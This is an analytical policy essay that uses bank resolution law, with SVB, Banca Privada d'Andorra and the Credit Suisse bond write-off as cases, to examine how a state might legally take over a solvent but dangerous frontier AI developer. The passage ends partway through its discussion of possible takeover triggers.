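# Bank resolution as a model for taking over thriving but dangerous AI developers

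## What bank resolution does, and how a thriving AI developer differs

Bank resolution is a legal procedure in which a public authority takes control of a failing bank, keeps its vital services running and puts the losses on the bank's owners and creditors. It replaces ordinary bankruptcy, which is too slow for a business whose customers can withdraw their money in a day or two. In the United States, resolution is the job of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency that also insures bank deposits, typically up to $250,000. Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, counts 3,520 bank failures since the FDIC was created in 1933, and only five years without one.

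A government might want a similar power over a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, if it came to think those models too dangerous to leave in the company's hands. Bank law is a sensible place to start. Its drafters have already had to settle who decides, on what finding, how control changes hands when the owners object, who bears the loss and how the business gets back into private ownership. But they settled all this for firms on the way down. A developer with dangerous models may well be a thriving developer: solvent, growing and highly valued at the moment when the state considers a takeover. (A takeover here means that the state assumes control of the company's management, its assets or both, whether or not it also becomes the owner.)

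### Why banks do not go through ordinary bankruptcy

Creditors force only a small fraction of American corporate bankruptcies; companies file the rest themselves. A court then oversees a sale of the assets or a reorganisation of the debts, which can take years. When banks went through this process in the half century or so before 1933, Zhang writes, unwinding a failed bank took about six years and depositors got back a fraction of their money. Depositors knew this, so they rushed to withdraw at any hint of trouble. A bank's failure also wiped out the value of what its loan officers knew about local borrowers, which no creditor could sell.

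American law therefore takes control of the timing and process away from the firm. Regulators decide when to close a bank, and the FDIC then acts as receiver, with little involvement from the courts. Receivership winds up a financial firm, while conservatorship, a related form of public control, keeps the firm running so that it can recover.

The international template for such laws is the Financial Stability Board's *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024). The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its decisions are not binding, but the leaders of the G20 countries endorsed the document in November 2011, a month after the Board adopted it. The 2024 edition leaves the text of the twelve attributes unchanged. They cover which firms fall under the regime, which authority acts and with what powers, what protects creditors, where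 the money comes from, how countries cooperate, and what firms and authorities must prepare beforehand.

The authority can dismiss directors and managers, claw back bonuses, cancel or convert debt, and transfer shares or assets without the consent of shareholders or creditors. It can also stop the firm's trading partners from ending their contracts merely because of the takeover, but only briefly; the Board gives the example of two business days. Courts may award compensation afterwards, but the Board advises legislators not to let them halt or reverse steps that the authority took lawfully and in good faith. The Board treats temporary public ownership as a last resort, and says a country that allows it should have a way to recover the state's losses from creditors or the industry.

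### The steps, and how Silicon Valley Bank went through them

When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed in March 2023, regulators went through nearly every step of the procedure in a little over two weeks. SVB lent to technology start-ups and held the cash of their venture capital backers. At the end of 2022 it had about $209 billion in assets, making it the sixteenth-largest bank in the United States.

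Resolution starts with supervision, long before a bank fails. Examiners inspect the bank, rate it and tell its managers what to fix. In *Bank Oversight* (2023), Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate that supervisors had issued Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) six findings on its handling of liquidity near the end of 2021 and three more in May 2022 on its board, risk management and internal audit. They lowered its management rating that summer and issued a finding on interest-rate risk in November. SVB still failed. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) faulted the supervisors for lowering ratings late and for not looking closely enough at how rising rates affected SVB's bonds. As part of supervision, large banks and their authorities also prepare recovery and resolution plans while the bank is healthy,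 and SVB had filed one with the FDIC in 2022.

The bank was vulnerable because it had put a large inflow of deposits into long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. On Wednesday, 8 March, its parent company announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities and a plan to raise new capital. On Thursday customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, which was about a quarter of the bank's $166 billion in deposits and more than two and a half times its capital. By the close of business its cash balance was minus $958 million, according to the regulator's closing order, which Fortune (2023) reported. On Friday customers asked for another $100 billion, bringing the two-day total to roughly 85 percent of deposits. They hurried because most of their money was uninsured; the inspector general's office put the uninsured share of deposits at over 94 percent.

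Resolution begins when an authority finds that a bank is "failing or likely to fail", meaning that it is no longer viable, or soon will not be, and has no reasonable prospect of recovery. A finding that by law allows or requires an authority to act is called a trigger. The Financial Stability Board wants this one to come early, before a bank's debts exceed its assets and before all of the owners' capital has gone, so an authority may take over a bank that is still solvent on paper. In practice, supervisors are under pressure to delay. Holding off when grounds for action already exist is called forbearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) reports that frequent forbearance in the 1980s in many cases deepened the losses before regulators shut the banks, and that Congress tightened the rules in 1991. The finding on SVB took no deliberation. California's regulator closed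 the bank on Friday, 10 March, citing inadequate liquidity and insolvency, and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

Before using its full powers, a resolution authority normally has to show that an ordinary liquidation would not serve the public interest as well. *Resolving a Systemic Bank & How to Fund It* (Rappaport and Vrbaski, 2025) explains that a small bank can go through a process much like that of any failed business, while liquidating a large one may interrupt vital services and spread panic. In the United States, by contrast, failing insured banks go to the FDIC whatever their size, and the FDIC must choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. The public-interest test applies when officials want to spend more than that. They then need the approval of two-thirds of the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and a determination by the Treasury Secretary, in consultation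 with the President, that the cheapest method would have serious adverse effects on the economy or on financial stability. *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that officials took roughly two days to reach this decision for SVB and for Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed the same weekend. They made it on Sunday, 12 March.

The FDIC prefers to take over a failing bank on a Friday evening and reopen it on Monday morning. On Monday, 13 March, the FDIC (2023) announced that it had moved all of SVB's deposits and substantially all of its assets into a bridge bank, a temporary, publicly controlled bank that holds a failed bank's sound business until a buyer is found. Customers kept their cards and cheques and had full access to their money. The FDIC removed the senior managers and appointed Tim Mayopoulos, a former head of the mortgage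 company Fannie Mae, as chief executive.

Losses fall in a fixed order, first on shareholders, then on holders of subordinated debt, then on senior creditors. Where the law provides for it, the authority can also turn creditors' claims into shares, which gives the bank new capital without public money (a "bail-in"). The "no creditor worse off" rule limits these losses. Nobody may receive less in resolution than they would in an ordinary insolvency of the same firm, and the state compensates anyone who does. In the Financial Stability Board's text, the rule covers creditors. The Bank for International Settlements' summary, *FSB Key Attributes* (2019), extends the protection to shareholders, which matters much more when the firm is worth something than when a bank has failed.

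At SVB, the shareholders and some unsecured lenders lost their money, while depositors kept all of theirs. The FDIC estimates that covering the uninsured deposits at SVB and Signature cost it $16.7 billion, which it sought to recover through a special charge on 110 other banks.

The last steps are the transfer to a buyer and the return to private hands. These usually happen together, because the FDIC finds a buyer before it closes the bank; sales to another bank account for 71 percent of the resolutions in Zhang's table. The FDIC uses a bridge bank when it has no time to find a buyer first. SVB's bridge bank lasted two weeks. On 27 March its seventeen branches opened as branches of First Citizens, a North Carolina bank. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *First Citizens Assumes All Deposits and Loans of Silicon Valley Bridge Bank* (2023), First Citizens took over all deposits and loans and bought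 about $72 billion of assets at a discount of $16.5 billion.

After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets the FDIC take over an entire financial group, including its parent company, when bankruptcy would endanger financial stability. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank Failures* (2023) notes that the FDIC did not use this authority for SVB's parent, which filed for ordinary bankruptcy on 17 March.

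Zhang thinks regulators will almost never try an untested tool in the middle of a panic, and that a tool for single firms cannot calm a whole system anyway. Credit Suisse is stronger evidence for his view than SVB. The authority applies only where bankruptcy would do wider harm, and once SVB's depositors were safe, there may have been no case for using it. In the same month, the Swiss authorities had a resolution approach planned for Credit Suisse, a far larger bank, but chose a bailout.

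His remedy is to let regulators practise on somewhat smaller firms. That would be hard to do with AI, where only a handful of companies work at the frontier and regulators would have had no practice before the first takeover.

### What a thriving developer looks like in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first frontier developer with publicly traded shares on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion in the offering, the largest on record, and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the company's market value at the end of the first day at about $1.3 trillion on the shares outstanding, or $1.8 trillion counting stock options and similar claims. CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives roughly $1.75 trillion. Such valuations change quickly. The Paypers article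 reports that prospective buyers' estimates of a fair price fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion after a fall in technology shares on 5 November.

Revenue is easier to pin down for Anthropic than for its main rival. The company's annualised run rate, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, was $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month before, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The figure comes from the company's filing for the share offering, where a false number would expose it to lawsuits. It also fits third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, which is about $68 billion a year, since the business was still growing. Run rate doesn't measure profit, however. Computing alone cost nearly $9 billion in the first half of the year, and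 The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) reported that some investors doubt AI firms can turn growth into profit.

OpenAI's revenue is known only from leaks. One unnamed source told Reuters in October that the company had reported $50 billion of annualised revenue to investors and expected $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had reported in September that annualised revenue was already close to $70 billion. The two figures may measure different things, and neither deserves much weight. OpenAI is reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

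These companies could also be called dangerous, partly by their own account. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms meant to oversee it. In September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk, the top level of its own safety framework. Critical is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability fixed in advance at which extra duties or powers apply. OpenAI set the threshold and rated the model itself, so the rating does not legally trigger duties or powers for anyone else. Still, a government arguing that a trillion-dollar company had built something hazardous could start by citing the company's own rating.

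### Bank B and Developer D

Two invented firms make the contrast easier to work with. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

Bank B owes 190 to depositors and other creditors. Its assets are worth 191 if it keeps operating and 170 in a forced sale. Developer D has shares worth 800 and debts of 40, so investors value the whole business at 840. Its parts (computers, offices, transferable contracts) would sell for 90. A firm's going-concern value is what it is worth as a working business, and for both firms this is higher than the value of the parts.

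| | Bank B | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Going-concern value | 191 | 840 |
| Debts | 190 | 40 |
| Owners' stake while the firm operates | 1 | 800 |
| Value in a forced sale | 170 | 90 |
| Left for owners after a forced sale | 0 | 50 |
| Creditors' loss in a forced sale | 20 | 0 |

Bank B is a textbook candidate for resolution. It is still solvent, but only by about half a percent of its assets. Breaking it up would destroy 21 in value, with the owners losing 1 and the creditors 20. If the authority takes the bank over, keeps it running and sells it for close to 191, the creditors are repaid in full and the owners lose at most 1. Since the owners would have received nothing in a liquidation, the rule of no creditor worse off gives them no claim.

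If Developer D went through the same procedure, the arithmetic would no longer help, because D can pay its debts twenty times over and so has no loss to share out. A break-up would destroy 750, all of it the owners' money. Under the rule, they would still be guaranteed only the 50 they would get in a liquidation, which is one-sixteenth of what their shares sell for. Compensation law would determine whether a state could pay them only that much.

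### Incentives, consent and timing

The owners of Bank B have so little left that their interests conflict with everyone else's. Suppose the managers can place a bet that wins or loses 10 with equal odds. If it wins, the owners hold 11. If it loses, the bank has 181 against debts of 190, so the owners hold nothing and the creditors are short by 9. The bet has an expected value of zero, yet it raises the owners' expected stake from 1 to 5.5 at the creditors' expense. This incentive to gamble is a large part of the case against forbearance and a good reason to take the decision away from the owners.

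Developer D's owners have no reason to make such a bet, because they would bear the loss as well as keep the win. With 800 at stake, they should be rather careful with the company, but they have less reason to be careful about harm to outsiders. If one of D's models did 3,000 of damage, the shareholders could lose at most their 800, and everyone else would bear the rest. A regulator can say that Bank B's owners have stopped caring whether the firm survives, but it can't say the same of D's owners, who care intensely and whose stake a takeover would threaten. Founders and employees can have large stakes too. Anthropic's seven co-founders, including its chief executive, together hold about 10 percent, worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price, and the listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper.

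A bank resolution authority can legally override shareholders, so it does not need their consent. A bank at the end of a run also rarely has much to gain by resisting. By Friday morning, SVB's managers expected withdrawals even larger than Thursday's and had neither the cash nor the collateral to meet them, so refusing to give up control would have gained the shareholders nothing. The Financial Stability Board's standard also shields directors from shareholder lawsuits when they comply with the authority, which gives them one less reason to resist.

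D's board has money for lawyers, customers who would complain loudly, and shareholders with many reasons to sue any director who gave in early. The best banking example of how a recovering firm behaves is a mild one, and it involves aid rather than seizure. During the 2008–2009 financial crisis, American officials offered Bank of America a partial guarantee on $118 billion of its assets, in anticipation of market pressure. Markets steadied before the deal was final, and the bank paid a fee to get out of it.

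Timing is also a problem. As a bank nears its trigger, it loses capital, which strengthens the authority's ground for action and weakens the owners' reason to fight. At a developer, both grow together, because the ground for action is the ability of its models, which is also what customers pay for. The source who spoke to Reuters about OpenAI's revenue said the company had told investors that growth accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI rates as Critical. The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from somewhat over 1,500 to 11,900 in the first nine months of 2026. A state that waits for better evidence about D will probably get it, but will then face a richer company with more people depending on it.

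Some banks look like thriving firms until a few days before they fail. SVB had quadrupled in size in a few years and reported record earnings for 2021. Judging by its reported assets, it cannot have been on the FDIC's list of problem banks at the end of 2022, ten weeks before it closed. Developers can also lose value quickly, as Anthropic was estimated to have done in the autumn of 2026. If D's shares fell from 800 to 400 in a general slump, the owners would have half as much to defend and might resist a takeover less, but D's models would be just as dangerous.

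## Banks that were seized or closed while still solvent

SVB had run out of cash when California's regulator closed it, and Bank B is within half a percent of insolvency. But American regulators may also take over a bank that has plenty of money, which makes bank law more relevant to a government worried about a company worth $800 billion. In 2015 the government of Andorra, a small country between France and Spain, did something similar after the United States accused an Andorran bank of laundering money. How useful this is for dealing with a thriving developer depends on the grounds the authorities relied on and how the courts later judged them.

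The Financial Stability Board's early trigger can apply to a bank that is still solvent, but only if the bank can't carry on for much longer. The Board asks countries to set clear standards or indicators for judging this. The regime's scope also depends on the effects of failure, since it covers financial institutions that could be systemically significant or critical if they fail. Developer D can carry on very well, so the trigger wouldn't apply to it even if it were proven to endanger other people.

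### Grounds that do not depend on insolvency

American law is broader. The U.S. Code's *§ 1821. Insurance Funds*, which governs much of the FDIC's work, lists thirteen grounds for putting a bank into conservatorship or receivership, any one of which is enough. Only five directly concern a bank running out of money.

| Type of ground | What the regulator has to find |
|---|---|
| Lack of money (5 grounds) | Debts exceed assets; the bank probably cannot pay its depositors; losses will use up its capital; or it has too little capital, under two separate tests |
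| Bad practice (3) | Violations or unsafe practices have drained assets or earnings; the bank is in an "unsafe or unsound condition"; or a violation or unsafe practice is likely to weaken the bank or seriously harm depositors or the insurance fund |
| Disobedience (2) | The bank wilfully violated a final cease-and-desist order, or it hid records or assets or refused an inspection |
| Crime (1) | The bank has a conviction for money laundering or a related offence |
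| Status (2) | The bank's board or shareholders agree to the appointment, or the bank no longer has deposit insurance |

A court would probably read "unsafe or unsound condition" as a danger to the people whose money is in the bank, because the neighbouring grounds on the list concern practices that drain the bank's assets, weaken its finances or harm its depositors and their insurer. The list doesn't define the phrase, and its vagueness makes it look like the most useful one there for someone drafting an AI law. But the court's reading would probably exclude a company with a model that could run a devastating cyberattack, even though that company is surely in an unsafe condition in the everyday sense.

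The disobedience grounds do not require any loss. Suppose that Developer D were a bank with the same balance sheet. If its managers hid files from an examiner, a regulator could put a conservator in charge the next day, however rich the company was. But if they disclosed every file, and the files showed that D's main product was extremely dangerous to strangers, the regulator could use these grounds only after ordering D to stop, waiting for the order to become final, and showing that D had wilfully ignored it. These grounds exist to enforce supervision, so their usefulness depends on the inspections and orders that come before them.

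Money laundering is the only ground on the list where most of the harm falls outside the bank, which makes it the closest match to a dangerous AI model. It is also the narrowest, because the Attorney General must first notify the regulator in writing that the bank has been found guilty. By then a criminal court has established the facts, so the regulator doesn't have to judge how dangerous the bank is. A government worried about what a model can do would usually want to act before there was any crime to prosecute.

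For national banks, the Comptroller of the Currency, a Treasury official, applies the list. Under *12 USC 203*, the Comptroller may appoint a conservator without prior notice or a hearing. The bank has 20 days to sue, and the judge may undo the appointment only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. In the meantime, courts may not restrain the conservator. The bank can't get a court review if its board or shareholders agreed to the appointment, or if it has lost its deposit insurance.

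Broad deference to regulators is easier to defend when they act on something that has already happened, such as a hidden ledger or a defied order, than when they act on a forecast of what a model might do. Banks also asked for the charter and deposit insurance that bring them under resolution rules, and no AI developer has a charter of this kind.

### Banca Privada d'Andorra

The closest real case to a takeover on grounds of danger is Banca Privada d'Andorra (BPA), then Andorra's third-largest bank, with €1.79 billion in assets. Two brothers, Ramon and Higini Cierco, were its majority shareholders. On 10 March 2015 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, named BPA a foreign institution "of primary money laundering concern". The accusation concerned the bank's customers and controls, not its finances. FinCEN alleged that senior managers had for years knowingly helped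 people who laundered money for international criminal groups.

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act let FinCEN regulate how American banks dealt with BPA, but FinCEN had no power over the Andorran bank's ownership or management. It proposed the harshest of the Act's five "special measures", a ban on American banks holding correspondent accounts for BPA. Foreign banks need these accounts, directly or through another bank, to move dollars. The proposal would also have required American banks to warn their foreign partners not to give BPA access through the partners' accounts.

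FinCEN can impose such a ban only by regulation, which means publishing a proposal, taking comments and then issuing a final rule, but in practice the proposal is enough. According to a 2008 GAO report quoted in *Cierco v. Mnuchin* (2017), the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in the owners' American lawsuit, almost all American institutions stop dealing with a named bank as soon as the proposal appears, because they fear for their reputations and don't want to risk penalties. FinCEN counted just four covered American institutions with accounts for BPA, but the damage went well beyond them. According to Sanction Law's *FinCEN Withdraws Section 311 Designation for BPA* (2016), banks quickly cut their ties to BPA, and a subsidiary, Banco de Madrid, filed for bankruptcy within a week.

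The Andorran authorities moved almost as fast. FinCEN's *Withdrawal of Finding Regarding Banca Privada d'Andorra* (2016) gives the dates. On 11 March the regulator sent two representatives to oversee the bank. On 12 March it suspended the board, the chief executive and two other senior managers, and gave full control to special administrators. On 13 March the police arrested the chief executive on suspicion of money laundering.

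Andorra had no bank resolution agency at that point. Parliament created one in April, known by its Catalan initials, AREB. AREB says the law that created it lets it replace the will of those who hold the bank's assets and liabilities with its own. On 24 April the regulator reported that BPA was not viable and that private measures could not rescue it within a reasonable time. AREB took over three days later. The authorities had been running the bank for six weeks before anyone made the finding that normally opens a resolution.

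AREB then resolved BPA in a fairly ordinary way. It separated the bank's "good" assets and clients from the "bad" ones, moved the good ones to a bridge bank called Vall Banc, and sold Vall Banc to J.C. Flowers, an American investment firm, in July 2016. Vall Banc did not take on the managers whom FinCEN had described. AREB told a parliamentary committee that 96 percent of BPA's clients, holding about 85 percent of the money, eventually got their full balances back (*Compareixença davant la Comissió Legislativa de Finances i Pressupost*, 2023). FinCEN withdrew its finding in March 2016, before the sale was complete, because BPA no longer operated in a way that threatened the American financial system.

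The authorities could separate the danger from most of the bank by going through its clients, keeping the lawful ones and leaving the rest behind, although this took until 2022. At an AI developer, however, the dangerous model may well be the product that most customers are paying for.

It is harder to say whether BPA was solvent on the day of FinCEN's announcement. The owners claimed in a PR Newswire press release, *The Cierco Brothers Intend to Take All Necessary and Appropriate Action*, that the bank had been worth more than €500 million. AREB valued it at minus €103.1 million, or minus €374.4 million in a liquidation. Both figures could be right, because AREB valued the bank as of 31 May 2015, almost twelve weeks after the announcement, when BPA had lost its banking partners and its management. Both sides had a stake in the valuation, since a negative value left the owners with nothing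 to claim.

The sale doesn't settle the matter either, because accounts of the price differ. All Andorra's *AREB made a decision to sell “clean assets” of Banca Privada d’Andorra* gives €29 million, the owners said only €7.5 million would be paid at closing, and AREB's slides list about €3.8 million beside the sale. Even the highest figure is a tiny fraction of the owners' valuation, but a forced sale of part of a disgraced bank is poor evidence of what the whole bank was worth before the scandal.

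What seems reasonably clear is that bad loans did not bring BPA down. An official finding of danger cut the bank off from its partners, the loss of partners made it unviable, and the lack of viability was then the legal ground for resolution. As a precedent for seizing a firm that is dangerous but still thriving, this is weaker than it first appears. The Andorran authorities never had to defend the claim that danger alone was a sufficient reason, because by April they had the usual one. (A state's finding against an AI developer might drive away customers in a similar way, and so create its own financial emergency.)

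### What bank owners got from the courts

The Cierco brothers sued FinCEN in Washington in October 2015, seven months after the seizure. They asked the court to declare FinCEN's notices unlawful and order their withdrawal, arguing that FinCEN had ignored relevant evidence, relied on inaccurate evidence and imposed a disproportionate penalty. FinCEN voluntarily withdrew the notices while the case was pending. The trial court dismissed the case in May 2016.

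A year later the D.C. Circuit also dismissed the case, for somewhat different reasons. The withdrawal had already given the owners what they asked for in their first claim, and they had not shown that the declaration they sought would do anything to repair their loss. No American court ever decided whether FinCEN had been right about BPA. An agency whose preliminary finding is enough to ruin a firm can get what it wants without a final decision, which may leave a judge nothing to review.

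FinCEN did impose the ban on FBME Bank, which had a Tanzanian charter but operated mainly from Cyprus. Money Laundering News reports that the federal trial court in Washington blocked FinCEN twice before upholding the measure on 14 April 2017. So judicial review has some force even in this field, where judges defer heavily to the government. But winning twice did not save FBME from the ban, because FinCEN could try again, and a bank whose partners leave at the first accusation is poorly placed to wait for the outcome.

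In Andorra the owners repeatedly lost in court. In January 2020 a court dismissed their challenge to the resolution plan and AREB's valuation, according to Andorra's constitutional court, the Tribunal Constitucional. They also challenged a recapitalisation of the bank that AREB had ordered in 2016, and lost in 2019 and again on appeal in 2020. By November 2023 AREB had faced 144 administrative cases, of which 15 were still open, and it told parliament that the courts had upheld all its decisions up to then. This is the agency's own account, but the judgments it lists are consistent with that account.

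The owners also sued the Andorran government and the regulator for damages, according to PR Newswire's *BPA's Majority Shareholders Sue Andorran Authorities for 364.6 Million Euros In Damages* (2016). The litigation was still going ten years after the seizure. The Tribunal Constitucional's *Causa 2025-56 i 57-RE* (2025) concerns appeals that the family filed in June 2025.

The criminal courts were slow too. Ara's *First ruling in the BPA case* reports the first major verdict, in which 18 former executives and employees were convicted of laundering money for a single client between 2008 and 2011. It came seven and a half years after the hearings began, and the defendants could still appeal. If Andorra had had to wait for a conviction, as an American regulator would under the money-laundering ground in the federal list, BPA's old managers could have kept running the bank all that time. In a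 danger-based ground for AI developers, requiring proof of a crime would likewise protect owners against mistaken accusations but make the ground nearly useless in an emergency.

### The write-off of Credit Suisse's bonds

The state wiped out some of Credit Suisse's investors in the bank's bailout, and a court later held that the bank still met its capital requirements on that day.

Those investors held Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, whose buyers accept that they may lose everything if the bank gets into serious trouble. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities announced that UBS, the other big Swiss international bank, would take over Credit Suisse with state support. The same day FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. The shareholders, who would normally bear losses before any bondholder,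 received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. About 3,000 complainants brought some 360 cases against FINMA's order.

The Swiss Federal Administrative Court decided one of these cases on 1 October 2025 and revoked the order to write off Credit Suisse's bonds. The court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025) explains that the bonds' terms allowed a write-off only after a "viability event", and that none had occurred because Credit Suisse had enough capital. The government and the central bank had helped it with liquidity, the ready cash a bank needs to meet withdrawals, but this had no direct effect on its capital. FINMA and UBS had also argued that the bonds would have been worthless under any scenario. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the court disagreed, partly because the price UBS paid showed that Credit Suisse still had value.

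Credit Suisse was not a healthy bank when the state intervened, since it needed a public liquidity backstop of up to 100 billion francs. American regulators can seize a bank that is likely to be unable to meet its depositors' demands, however much capital it has on paper. The Swiss ruling depended on what the bond contracts meant by viability, but it still shows how long the parties can argue over whether a bank is viable, even when customers are fleeing. Whether an AI model is too dangerous would be much more open to argument.

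The other half of the ruling matters more for a thriving developer. Without a viability event in the contract, FINMA could still have cancelled the bonds if a statute had allowed it. The court found that a serious interference with property rights needs a clear and formal legal basis, and that FINMA had none. It found that the protective measures in the banking act were meant for something else and were too vague. The government had written its emergency provision on the same day that FINMA used it, and the court held that the provision violated the constitution in several respects, including the guarantee of ownership.

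These investors had bought bonds designed to absorb losses, and their 16.5 billion francs is small next to the 800 billion that D's shareholders have at stake. A government that plans to create a takeover power by decree on the day it needs one should expect at least as much difficulty in court.

Andorra's courts upheld what AREB did under a resolution law passed weeks after the seizure, but the case differs from the Swiss one. Andorra's parliament passed the law, whereas the Swiss government amended its own emergency ordinance. AREB also valued the owners' stake at less than nothing, so the judges could accept that the owners had lost little in the resolution itself, but no valuation of D would be negative.

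The Swiss judgment is also not final. FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal, and UBS appealed too. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* explains that the Federal Supreme Court has suspended the effect of the ruling, so the bonds remain written off for now. The Federal Administrative Court's *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025) put the remaining cases on hold until the Supreme Court decides. The Supreme Court had not ruled by autumn 2026, three and a half years after the write-off.

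Bondholders have also brought claims outside the Swiss courts. A group of international investors sued Switzerland in New York for about $370 million, but in July 2026 an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim, because Switzerland had acted as a regulator, not a market participant, and so had immunity (Bluewin, *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*). Japanese bondholders have brought an arbitration claim under a trade agreement between Japan and Switzerland that protects investors against unlawful expropriation. In *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*, Khosa (2026) thinks that the October ruling strengthens such claims, but his law firm is helping to assemble a group of claimants. A state that took over an AI developer with foreign shareholders could likewise face arbitration as well as lawsuits in its own courts.

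Two decisions suggest that the Swiss Supreme Court may be more lenient towards the government than the lower court was, though neither settles the bond case. In September 2026 it upheld the finance ministry's order to cut or cancel the bonuses of Credit Suisse's senior staff, overturning a ruling that could have benefited about 1,000 people. It has also rejected a damages claim against the state over the merger. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) describes that decision as upholding the use of emergency powers.

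The bonus ruling shows how much the government's position depended on the rescue. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* quotes the judges as saying that the size of the state aid created a public interest in preventing unreasonably high pay. They also refused to treat UBS's later repayment of its state aid commitments as a reason to pay the bonuses. Developer D takes no state aid and funds its bonuses from customers' payments, so a government that wanted to control pay there would need a different justification.

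## Choosing the trigger and the moment

A law that let the state take over Developer D because its models are dangerous would have to specify which finding triggers the takeover and how long officials may then wait to act. Bank law specifies both in detail, partly because regulators can measure capital. D has ample capital, so its trigger would have to be something other than a capital shortfall.

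### Capital ratios and deadlines

In 1991, after the forbearance of the 1980s, Congress added a schedule called prompt corrective action to the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. It sorts insured banks into five categories by capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. Regulators use several ratios, and a bank that misses any one of them drops into the lower category. Two of them appear below. (Risk-weighted assets are a bank's assets after a discount for the safer ones, such as government bonds.)

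| Category | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Core capital / all assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Minor limits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators can force a share sale or a merger, or replace managers |
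| Critically undercapitalised | (not used) | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Receivership or conservatorship within 90 days |

Takeover is the default under the 90-day rule. To wait or do something else, the regulator needs the FDIC's agreement and must document why the alternative would work better.

Bank B has capital of 1 on assets of 191, or about 0.5 percent. It still had capital of 3.8 when it fell below 2 percent, so a regulator who acted that day would have had some of the owners' money left to cover unexpected losses. Developer D has capital of 800 on assets of 840, or 95 percent.

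The European Union's Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive relies more on judgement. An authority may resolve a bank only if three conditions hold. First, the bank must be failing or likely to fail, meaning that, now or soon, it doesn't qualify for its licence, owes more than it owns, can't pay its debts or needs extraordinary public support. Second, there must be no reasonable prospect that a private rescue or a supervisory measure would prevent the failure in time. Third, resolution must be necessary in the public interest, meaning that ordinary insolvency would not protect such things as financial stability and insured deposits equally well.

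Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act, which officials did not use for SVB's parent, has similar conditions. The Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President, must find that the firm is in default or in danger of default, that no viable private alternative would prevent the default, and that ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability.

D could never meet the test that a firm be failing. The other two tests would apply with modest changes, since they concern alternatives and consequences, which matter as much for a dangerous firm as for an insolvent one. A drafter would need a new list of public aims, because the bank list doesn't include stopping a model from being used for cyberattacks.

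### Why supervisors still delay

SVB failed without triggering the 90-day deadline. Just before it collapsed, its capital was a little under 8 percent of its assets, nearly four times the critical level. Accounting rules let it keep most of its long-term bonds on the books at roughly what it had paid for them, so its capital ratios did not reflect most of the fall in their market value. None of its supervisors' findings triggered a deadline either. A deadline helps only if the measure that triggers it changes early enough, and the bank itself reports that measure.

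Officials also have ordinary human reasons to wait. Whoever closes a bank is blamed for what follows, while the harm from waiting comes later and falls mostly on others. The bank might also recover if they wait.

These reasons would be stronger with D, whose business is thriving and whose best customers may include the government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* mentions reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agency that depends on a model is unlikely to be the first to ask for its shutdown.

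Bad news would not force the authorities to act either. When a bank's trouble becomes known, its depositors leave, and forbearance usually ends when the money runs out. News that D's model is extraordinarily good at finding flaws in software would bring in customers, so forbearance towards D could continue until there was a disaster.

Faster AI development also makes a fixed grace period riskier. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a 90-day grace period allows about as much progress as 180 days did the year before.

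### What could trigger a takeover of a developer

The obvious candidates are a model that crosses a capability threshold, a serious incident, and a company's refusal to obey an order.

A capability threshold is the closest equivalent to a bank's capital ratio, because officials can set it in advance and test models against it. Developers have already set some themselves, including OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber risk. Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues that a developer that restricts a model in this way has already "conceded the central premise behind state control".

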